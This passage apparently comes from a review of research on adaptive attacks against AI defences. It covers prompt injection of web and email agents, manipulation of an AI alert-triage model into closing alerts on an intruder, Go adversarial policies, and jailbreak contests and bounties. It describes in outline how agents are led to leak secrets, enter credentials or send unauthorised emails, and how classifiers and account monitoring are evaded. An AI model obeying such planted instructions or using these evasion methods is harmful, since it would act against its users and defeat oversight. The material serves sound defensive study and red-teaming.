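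The only two configurations that never leaked used ordinary program code to check each reply and block it if it contained text from the hidden instructions. The team ran each of them three times for 500 rounds and reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. Such a filter has an advantage over the other defences because it only compares strings of text, so no message can persuade it to let a secret through. It also has only a short list of secrets to look for, while a filter on incoming messages has to cover every way of asking for them.

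However, the test could hardly have found a leak. The scoring program looked for the same strings as the filter, so the filter blocked almost any reply that would have counted. A reply that gave a secret in code or spelled it out letter by letter would have passed the filter and scored zero. The attacker also used these scores to choose which messages to develop, so the scores did not guide it toward such replies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded leaks. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

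With the output filter removed and all the other defences running together, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low to include even one complete secret. This result is better for those defences than the paper's conclusions suggest, since the paper claims complete disclosure across all nine configurations.

### New attacks and adapted attacks

A defence may fail a new test because the attacker has adapted to it, or because the test contains a kind of attack that the defence's designers never considered. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues distinguished between these causes in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). They tested agents that carry out tasks on websites. The attack was a harmless-looking pop-up whose button led to a page or file the attacker controlled. It succeeded if the agent typed login details,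 granted a permission or downloaded the file before the defence intervened.

The team first made a fixed set of 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that saw only screenshots and one that could also read a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attacking model that knew how each defence worked then had up to ten rounds to revise the wording and appearance of each page. The researchers tested each final page in three fresh runs, so a single lucky success during the search did not count.

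Most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 89 per cent of runs for the agent with the list and 92 per cent for the screenshot agent, and most defences changed those rates by only a few points. Several of these defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, but those pop-ups openly stated their malicious purpose. These defences therefore failed more because the attacks were new than because they were adaptive, but adaptation mattered a great deal for the three defences that had resisted the fixed pages.

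| Defence | Agent with list, fixed | Agent with list, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 16 | 81 | 24 | 78 |
| DeAction | 70 | 74 | 61 | 88 |
| In-context examples | 91 | 95 | 37 | 70 |

The figures are percentages of runs in which the attack succeeded. SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, had the best result on the fixed pages, partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of visual complexity, which reacted to the plain borders of the test pages rather than to anything malicious. Most of that protection disappeared once the attacker could change the background. DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, kept more of its protection for the agent with the list, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

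The average success rate across all the defences rose from about 81 to 92 per cent for the agent with the list and from about 78 to 92 per cent for the screenshot agent. A fresh fixed set would therefore have exposed most of these weaknesses, though only the adaptive test exposed SnapGuard's.

### Attempts that raise the alarm

In the tests so far, a failed attempt had no consequences for the attacker. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) studied a setting where it would, using a simulation of a large company's network. A language model reads security alerts and closes those it considers harmless, and human analysts see the rest. An intruder can write text into some of the records the model reads, such as a program's name, hoping the model will close the alert about him.

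Fixed strings of planted instructions made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite close only one case and the stronger Gemini 4 close none. An adaptive attacker who saw only the model's verdict did much better by offering plausible excuses for the activity. Of 27 cases that flash-lite had not closed on its own, the attacker got it to close 22 per cent on the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17 per cent of 24 cases on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate.

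Most attempts backfired, with flash-lite calling the case malicious in 85 per cent of them and Gemini 4 in 81 per cent. Canale points out that defenders can therefore use probing as a signal. The simulation let the attacker start again after each failure, but in a real company the alert would stay open and an analyst might read it. If analysts acted on the first alert, the attacker's chance of success against flash-lite would be closer to 22 per cent than to 56 per cent. The attacker might not need planted text, however, because flash-lite had already closed 19 of the original 46 cases without it.

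Canale also tested a complete system in which a fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks he targeted. He twice got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but another alert about the same attack remained. Because he targeted only seven attacks, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 35 per cent.

### From the laboratory to a system in use

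Laboratory attackers can send as many queries as their budget allows, and some attacks need only a small budget. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the median successful search took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Even at ten cents a query, that is at most $11. A method such as GCG, which uses 256,000 queries, would cost $25,600 at the same rate, which would rule out most attacks.

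In the laboratory, the search method received each detector's confidence score and the agent's full response, whereas someone who plants text in a stranger's email may learn only whether the agent did what they wanted. An attacker can make up for this lack of feedback by practising on a copy of the agent. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them on two others with the same defences. The pages succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of runs, without any practice queries to the new agents.

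Operators of real systems can also ban accounts and repair weaknesses, which none of the main tests allow. An attack that works in the laboratory may therefore last only a few days against a deployed system. A repair is less useful, however, if it causes new errors. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages, it stopped all of them but also raised false alarms on 39 to 77 per cent of harmless pop-ups.

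Automatic judging can bias the results in either direction. Deep and colleagues' program could miss leaks, while Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed no real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. A real attacker who wants information also has trouble telling whether an attack has worked, because a model may comply but give a wrong answer. An attacker who wants an agent to send an email can check whether it arrives.

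Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large budget because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, rather than how much computation it takes to break. They followed a convention in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They accept a defence that relies on limits to the attacker's computing power only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology allows, as in cryptography. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not meet that standard.

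A defender who only needs attacks to be unprofitable can reasonably set a lower standard, since a defence that costs $1,000 to break may be enough to protect a $50 prize. But that defender has to know the cost, and a test of whether a defence can be broken at all measures it only roughly. The disagreement about the standard hardly matters for the defences in the table of AgentDojo results, because almost anyone could afford the successful attacks.

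The argument about poverty also does not cover the risk of being caught. A rich attacker can buy more queries, but each one may still alert an analyst, as most did in Canale's simulation. A laboratory test that allows unlimited attempts without detection is realistic when the attacker can practise on his own copy of the system, but if he has to practise on the real one, the test gives him an advantage he may not be able to buy.

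## Experiments in which both sides keep adapting

Most laboratory tests end once the researchers have broken a defence. A real defender would then repair the weakness, and the attacker would look for another. To find out whether a defender who keeps making repairs ends up safe, researchers have to let both sides continue.

One of the longest contests involves KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Go suits these experiments because the result of the game settles whether an attack worked, and the attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so its training might already have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

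### An opponent that loses to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Before each move, it uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

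In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It started with random moves and practised first against older versions of KataGo that used little search, because at that stage it would have lost almost every game to the full-strength version. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker must therefore be able to run the network on chosen positions, but does not need its parameters.

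The first successful opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The team blocked the trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the procedure against the repaired program produced an opponent with a different method. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. Amateurs also beat this opponent, because it otherwise plays poorly.

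This second opponent took about 2,220 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), compared with 20 for the first. The larger figure is 10 to 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, depending on the estimate. The repair therefore made the next attack require about a hundred times as much computation, although some of the extra training went into beating KataGo with search. The table shows how the second opponent did against KataGo without the new passing rule.

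| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's wins (%) |
|---|---|
| No search | 100 |
| 4,096 | 97 |
| 1 million | 82 |
| 10 million | 72 |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by 10 points or more.

A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. Professionals and hobbyists had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

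### Repairs and new opponents

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the old attacking program could not win any of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further against the new version, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

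In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest for another year and tested two more defences. The last column of the table gives the opponent's total training as a percentage of the defended program's.

| Defence | New opponent's method | KataGo's visits | Opponent's wins (%) | Training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
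| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, last in the series | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

All these settings except the last are far above the roughly 64 visits at which recent versions of KataGo surpass humans. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both December opponents to KataGo's training, but a new ring attack still beat the May version.

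For the second defence, the team alternated between training the defender and training the opponent. The defender trained until its win rate stopped improving, with 18 per cent of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The opponent then trained against the improved defender. At 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat the opponent it had trained against in more than 95 per cent of games. But after nine rounds, the last opponent still won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

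This defence also made the system weaker at ordinary Go. At equal search, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66 per cent of games. Software repairs can also stop a program from working properly, so *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents repair and re-attack programs, counts a repair as successful only if the program still builds and does its job.

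The third defence tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to ring attacks. The additional training for its opponent took about 410 GPU-days, less than the 563 needed to train the defender. The table shows a larger figure only because it includes the original ring opponent's training.

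*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a program that combines convolutional and transformer networks. The program did better than a purely convolutional one on a set of ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues describe it as still vulnerable.

### What each new attack cost

An attacker who already has a working opponent only has to train it further. Subtracting the earlier training from Tseng and colleagues' totals gives the extra training needed for each new ring attack on KataGo's official versions.

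| Version attacked | Extra training (GPU-days) | Opponent's wins at 4,096 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75 |

If a GPU-hour costs $1, the last attack cost about $7,000. KataGo had been practising ring positions for longer each time, yet the attacks on it did not get more expensive. This comparison is rough because the team varied its training schedule and KataGo's network also changed.

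The nine rounds of attack and repair worked better against an attacker that had to start almost from scratch. The separately trained opponent needed about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits. Its progress then stalled, and after 1,401 GPU-days it was winning 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The last opponent in the series, which had trained against every version of the defender, did much better at that setting. Repairs can therefore increase the compute a new attacker needs while an experienced attacker can still succeed with little.

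The new opponents in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the defender, but the ninth opponent beat those versions of the defender too. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the three earlier opponents had got stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the defence was finally working.

Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. The supply of new attacks to train on is therefore what limits the defender. A developer who waits for outsiders to find attacks learns of each one only after someone has used it, which is a strong reason for developers to attack their own systems first.

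### Why old attacks belong in the training data

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, the spammer kept returning to words that the filter had stopped treating as suspicious. In the nine-round KataGo contest, by contrast, each defender usually beat all the earlier opponents, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why memory matters. A player who always plays the move that beats the opponent's last one can cycle from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. If both players respond to the average of all the other's past moves, the share of each move approaches one-third, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach such an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

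The proof assumes that each player finds a true best response, but nobody can compute one for a game as large as Go, and training finds only a good one. The ring attacks also have many variants, which differ, for example, in the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People deal with all of them the same way, but KataGo seems to have to learn many of them separately. Nine rounds did not give it enough variants to learn the general rule.

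Something similar happened with a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining the program on attacks reduced their success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent. The original weak point almost disappeared, but a retrained attacker found another, which then accounted for most of the successful attacks. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed attacking and defending programs for robots through eight generations in each of two studies. Failures kept occurring, and the paper proposes that future studies also test each program against its earlier opponents.

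### Developers who attack their own language models

Developers can set up the same contest between two language models. One model writes attacks and receives a reward when they work, and the other trains to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user.

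OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to plant instructions that the agent would follow. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times. OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders do not see the agent's reasoning.

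In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. According to OpenAI, some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked and released it to all users of the browser. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

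This account establishes that the automated attacker found real weaknesses, but it gives no attack success rates before or after the retraining and reports no test by outsiders. Both would matter because each defender in the KataGo experiments did well against the opponent it had trained on and badly against the next. It would be most useful to test the new agent against an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Brave, a rival browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to prompt injection, but that warning was not a test of the new version.

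OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and hopes to keep making attacks harder.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates for successive Anthropic releases: 5.76 per cent against Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1. For persuasive requests sent only once, the least resource-intensive method tested, the rate rose from 0.42 per cent against Fable 5 to 7.63 per cent against Fable 5.1. In child safety, however, attacks that searched through many variations succeeded less than half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

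For the attacks that searched through many variations, the study attributes the difference between the two Fable releases largely to their refusal rates. The increase for persuasive requests was more worrying because it remained when the researchers counted only the requests the model had answered. The study concludes that Anthropic's repairs worked in the areas they targeted but did not carry over to others. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new release will be as robust as the last.

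### Conditions under which repairs settle down

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, build the attackers' response into the defender's choice of filter. Let x be the filter's settings, and P_x the distribution of inputs that people send when that filter is in use. Let f(y) be the cost of a filter y, and ε the largest error rate that the defender will accept. The defender looks for a filter x* that solves

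min_y f(y) subject to P_{x*}(y handles the input correctly) ≥ 1 − ε.

The filter x* must be the cheapest acceptable one for the inputs that result from deploying it, which makes it stable in the sense used in performative prediction.

The method for finding x* doesn't require a theory of what attackers want. The defender deploys a filter, collects N inputs, chooses the cheapest filter that handles all of them, and repeats the process with that one. Under some technical conditions, if the filter has a single adjustable setting, 90 inputs give 99 per cent confidence that the new filter will get at most 5 per cent of such inputs wrong, since 0.95^90 is just under 0.01. But this guarantee covers only the inputs that the previous filter provoked, and attackers can respond to the new filter once it is in use.

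Zhu and Han prove that the process converges if the attackers' response is weak enough. Suppose changing the current filter by some amount changes the best next filter by at most K times that amount. If K is less than 1, the distance to x* after t rounds is at most K^t times the original distance. With K = 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9 per cent of the distance. With K = 0.9, they are guaranteed to remove only about 65 per cent, and if K is 1 or more, there is no guarantee. A spammer who replaces his whole vocabulary after a small change to the filter could easily push K above 1.

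Attacks can still succeed after convergence, because the error limit ε applies to harmful and harmless inputs together. If 2 per cent of inputs are harmful and the defender accepts an error rate of 5 per cent, a filter could let every harmful input through and still meet the limit.

Zhu and Han tried the method on a simulated jailbreak filter, which settled quickly. The simulated attackers follow a formula, and no real person tried to get past the filter. The formula as printed is also flawed, because it moves harmful prompts deeper into the region the filter blocks, which would make them easier to catch. The convergence proof does not depend on this formula, but the example is no evidence that the filter would withstand people trying to evade it.

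### A simulated campaign against a model provider

A company that sells access to a language model can act against accounts as well as inputs. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) recommends measures that payment networks already use against fraud, such as limits on how fast an account can send requests and blocks on suspicious devices and internet addresses. A rate limit works regardless of the model or the attacker's goal. Lee claims that these tools keep card fraud to about 7 cents in every $100, and that most would also work for language models.

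There is no public collection of labelled attacks on such services, so Lee simulated every user and attacker in the data and set many of the parameters by hand. Real competitors have also run distillation campaigns. In a typical simulated one, the attacker divides the subjects to be copied from the model among about 12 accounts. The accounts first send harmless requests like a casual user's, then probe the service, and finally collect answers for about a month. The campaign succeeds if it covers 80 per cent of its subjects, and the attacker gives up once the provider has suspended 70 per cent of the accounts.

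When the provider suspends some of a skilled campaign's accounts, the simulated attacker shifts their work to the rest, each of which can do up to three times its normal amount. If the campaign has 12 accounts, the provider can suspend eight without slowing it, because the other four can do all the work. Suspending a ninth puts more than 70 per cent of the accounts out of action, and the campaign ends. In this model, it is therefore far better to find accounts that belong together and suspend them all at once. Careless attackers make such accounts easy to find by reusing addresses and devices, while skilled ones give almost every account its own.

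Lee then trained a detector on the simulated records. Its inputs included the number of accounts that shared an address or device, the speed of new registrations and each account's activity over the past week. When the detector flagged 1 per cent of innocent sessions, it caught 99.3 per cent of malicious ones. About a quarter of the sessions it flagged were innocent, because only 3.2 per cent of all sessions were malicious. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every malicious session caught.

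A real provider would not know which sessions were malicious. Lee therefore also scored the detector against labels like those a provider would have, which miss many attacks, arrive late and contain mistakes. On a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.993 with the true labels to 0.313 with these. Lee concludes that providers may greatly underestimate how well their detectors work.

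They may, but the simulation makes this more likely than it would be in practice. It assigns missed labels by chance within each type of attack, regardless of how well an account imitates an ordinary user. The detector can therefore learn from the attackers the provider caught to recognise similar ones the provider missed. In a real service, the attackers who escape detection are probably the ones who look most like ordinary users, and a detector trained on the others could miss them too.

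The simulated campaigns react to suspensions and rate limits but not to the trained detector, because Lee applied it to records of finished campaigns. The detector's 99.3 per cent catch rate was therefore measured on a fixed test set. Lee leaves contests between adapting attackers and defenders to later work.

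## Contests and bounties that pay people to attack

Lee's simulated attackers could try only what he had programmed them to try. Contests and bounties bring in people who choose their own methods and earn money if they succeed. A contest runs for a fixed period and usually ranks its entrants, while a bounty is an offer to pay for a particular kind of finding. Both are forms of red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The organisers set the rules and can record every attempt, including the failed ones that people who study real crime seldom see. The prize also gives a rough idea of what an attack costs, since people tend to give up when the work costs more than they expect to earn.

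### Early contests

In one challenge of the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), entrants altered phishing webpages, the fake sites that criminals use to collect passwords, to get them past machine-learning detectors. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) analysed the challenge as one of the real-world case studies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and published the submissions. They wanted to narrow the gap between researchers, who had written thousands of papers on vulnerable models, and practitioners, who remained sceptical. Contests are useful here because entrants can use whatever works, whether or not it resembles the attacks in research papers.

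*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for attacks on language models. In each of ten challenges, a model was instructed to do an ordinary task such as translation, and entrants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. The organisers had followed the best practices of the time and believed their instructions were robust, but entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have had no solution.

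Entrants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting them. Of 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7 per cent worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of 41,596 final submissions. The practice prompts included drafts and experiments, while most of the submissions were attacks that entrants already knew worked. A contest's success rate therefore means little without knowing what the organisers counted as an attempt.

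The scoring also affected which models people attacked. Contestants earned double points for ChatGPT and could win a separate $2,000 prize for a third model, Flan-T5. Schulhoff and colleagues had expected most entrants to choose GPT-3, which was the default and less well defended than ChatGPT, but it received only 10 per cent of the practice prompts.

Players of the online game *Tensor Trust* competed for imaginary money. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to protect an account with an access code, and other players tried to get in without knowing the code. A successful attack stole part of the account's balance, and a failed one earned the defender a small amount. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences from the game. These data cannot be used to put a dollar price on an attack, but they show that people will make a great many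 attacks without real payment.

Attackers in the game also revealed their methods to their victims, because players could see every attack on their own accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) notes that players could not read other people's attacks anywhere else in the game. Players copied the attacks that had worked against them, and effective methods spread through the game within weeks.

### Success per attempt and success by anyone

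Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, has run larger contests with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Entrants attacked simulated AI agents built on 22 language models. They pursued 44 goals, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, and could attack through the chat or plant instructions in material the agent read.

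A second contest, first held in late 2025, covered only planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The table compares these contests with HackAPrompt, and its count of HackAPrompt attempts includes practice prompts.

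| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Attempts that worked (%) | Achieved by at least one entrant | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | over 2,800 | 560,161 | 7.7 | 9 of 10 challenges | $37,500 |
| Agents, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | 3.4 | every goal, against every model | $171,800 |
| Planted instructions, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2 | 35 to 100% of goals, depending on the model | $40,000 |

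Zou and colleagues give a higher average success rate of 12.7 per cent for the 2025 agent contest. They divide successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Planted instructions worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. The next contest had a success rate of 3.2 per cent, but that rate was per attempt, and the contest used other models and required the attack to stay hidden. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that agents had become much better at resisting planted instructions.

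The choice of measure also changes how models compare. In the late 2025 contest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. About 12,000 attempts were made against it and 0.5 per cent succeeded, but those were enough for entrants to achieve 13 of 37 goals. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent of about 19,600 attempts succeeded, and entrants achieved all 37 goals. Attempts against Gemini succeeded 17 times as often, but entrants achieved less than three times as many goals against it.

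The 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 average about 324 for each of the 37 goals. If entrants had spread them evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, at least one attempt would have succeeded for about 30 goals. Entrants achieved only 13, probably because some goals were much easier than others and the attempts were not spread evenly.

The number of goals that at least one entrant achieves also depends on how long the contest lasts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of attacks. A longer contest would probably have increased the number of goals achieved against Claude Opus 4.5 while leaving the success rate per attempt about the same.

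The rate per attempt depends on the attackers as well as the model. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, five times the rate for all attempts. The 44 of these that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked especially well on the other models, succeeding between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each. Attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so some of the successes were partly luck.

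Entrants had several advantages over most real attackers. They could see the conversation their text would enter, they knew which action the agent had to take, and the organisers had asked for any filters around the models to be off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. This bound is reasonable for ordinary attackers with less information, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed it.

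Gray Swan has continued to run the contest on planted instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form customers use, and calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though Reflection is one of the sponsors and so not an independent judge. The prize money in Gray Swan's relaunched contest is $300,000, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

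### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered larger individual rewards for universal jailbreaks, which are harder to find. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic tried to prevent such jailbreaks with classifiers, separate models that screen what a user sends and what the chatbot writes. To test an early version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to seek answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000.

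Nobody won the full reward. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post on the same work, reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no participant got answers to more than six of the ten questions. But this early version was impractical for ordinary users because it also refused too many harmless requests.

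Sharma and colleagues traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count this as a classifier failure, but a real attacker would not care which part of the system let the answer through.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions to get past. Anthropic reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, although its chart suggests that 339 may be only the number who got past the first question. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

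That is about one complete success for every 75,000 chats, but the system still failed on every question. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, so the late successes could have come from the extra incentive as well as from practice. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000. Entrants also had help that a real attacker would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

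*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system that refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This result is encouraging, but if testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63 per cent of the time.

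Anthropic and OpenAI both now run ongoing bounties. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000.

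### What a prize reveals about cost

If someone claims a prize, the attack probably cost them less than the prize was worth to them. The two-person team that found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge spent at most 336 hours on it, the total if both worked all week without sleep. At $50 an hour, their time was worth at most $16,800, less than the $20,000 prize.

This limit applies only to that team. All the entrants together spent 3,700 hours, worth $185,000 at the same rate, and produced one universal jailbreak. Hiring people at random to find another might cost closer to that amount, but hiring the winners, or obtaining their method before Anthropic fixed the weakness, would cost far less.

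Some people also attack models for pleasure or reputation, so a prize can be worth less than the time and effort it takes to win. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who entered more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch the models fail. In the spring 2025 contest, the organisers paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack, which is a poor measure of what the entrants' time was worth.

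An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret than a claimed one, because testers may give up on an attack that would cost less than the prize to develop. Suppose a tester values her time at $50 an hour and thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being the first to win $25,000. Her expected reward is $2,500, which financially justifies at most 50 hours of work. An attack that takes 200 hours to develop would cost $10,000, well below the prize, but she would give up before finding it. Paying only the first winner makes this problem worse, because each additional competitor lowers her chance.

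The hours people spend without success are better evidence of what a jailbreak costs to find than the size of the prize. In Anthropic's first bounty, participants spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, that rate would be unlikely to exceed one per 1,600 hours. At $50 an hour, finding one would then cost at least about $79,000 on average, more than five times the maximum reward. However, the public challenge suggests that the rate is not constant, since all four complete successes came at the end, after entrants had time to learn.

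The rules can also leave a prize unclaimed even when a system has serious weaknesses. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, criticised Anthropic's first bounty for requiring a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the questions. He thought an attack that worked on only some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. A person who needs one dangerous answer doesn't need a method that also works on nine other questions. Anthropic justifies the stricter rule by arguing that a complicated weapons project requires reliable answers to many questions, so a universal jailbreak would help a non-expert much more than a single answer would.

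A larger reward does not necessarily mean that a finding is harder to make. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OpenAI's maximum reward for software flaws, which is more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak. The difference may reflect how hard the flaws are to find, but OpenAI also has reason to pay more for flaws that could do more damage.

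### Who does not enter

A criminal with a working attack may earn more by using it than by reporting it. An attack that brings in $5,000 a week would match OpenAI's $50,000 reward in ten weeks, if it keeps working and the criminal avoids arrest. Reporting it would probably end that income, because the developer could fix the weakness. A bounty can attract people who have no profitable use for a finding, but a spy or someone planning an attack with a weapon may not consider selling one.

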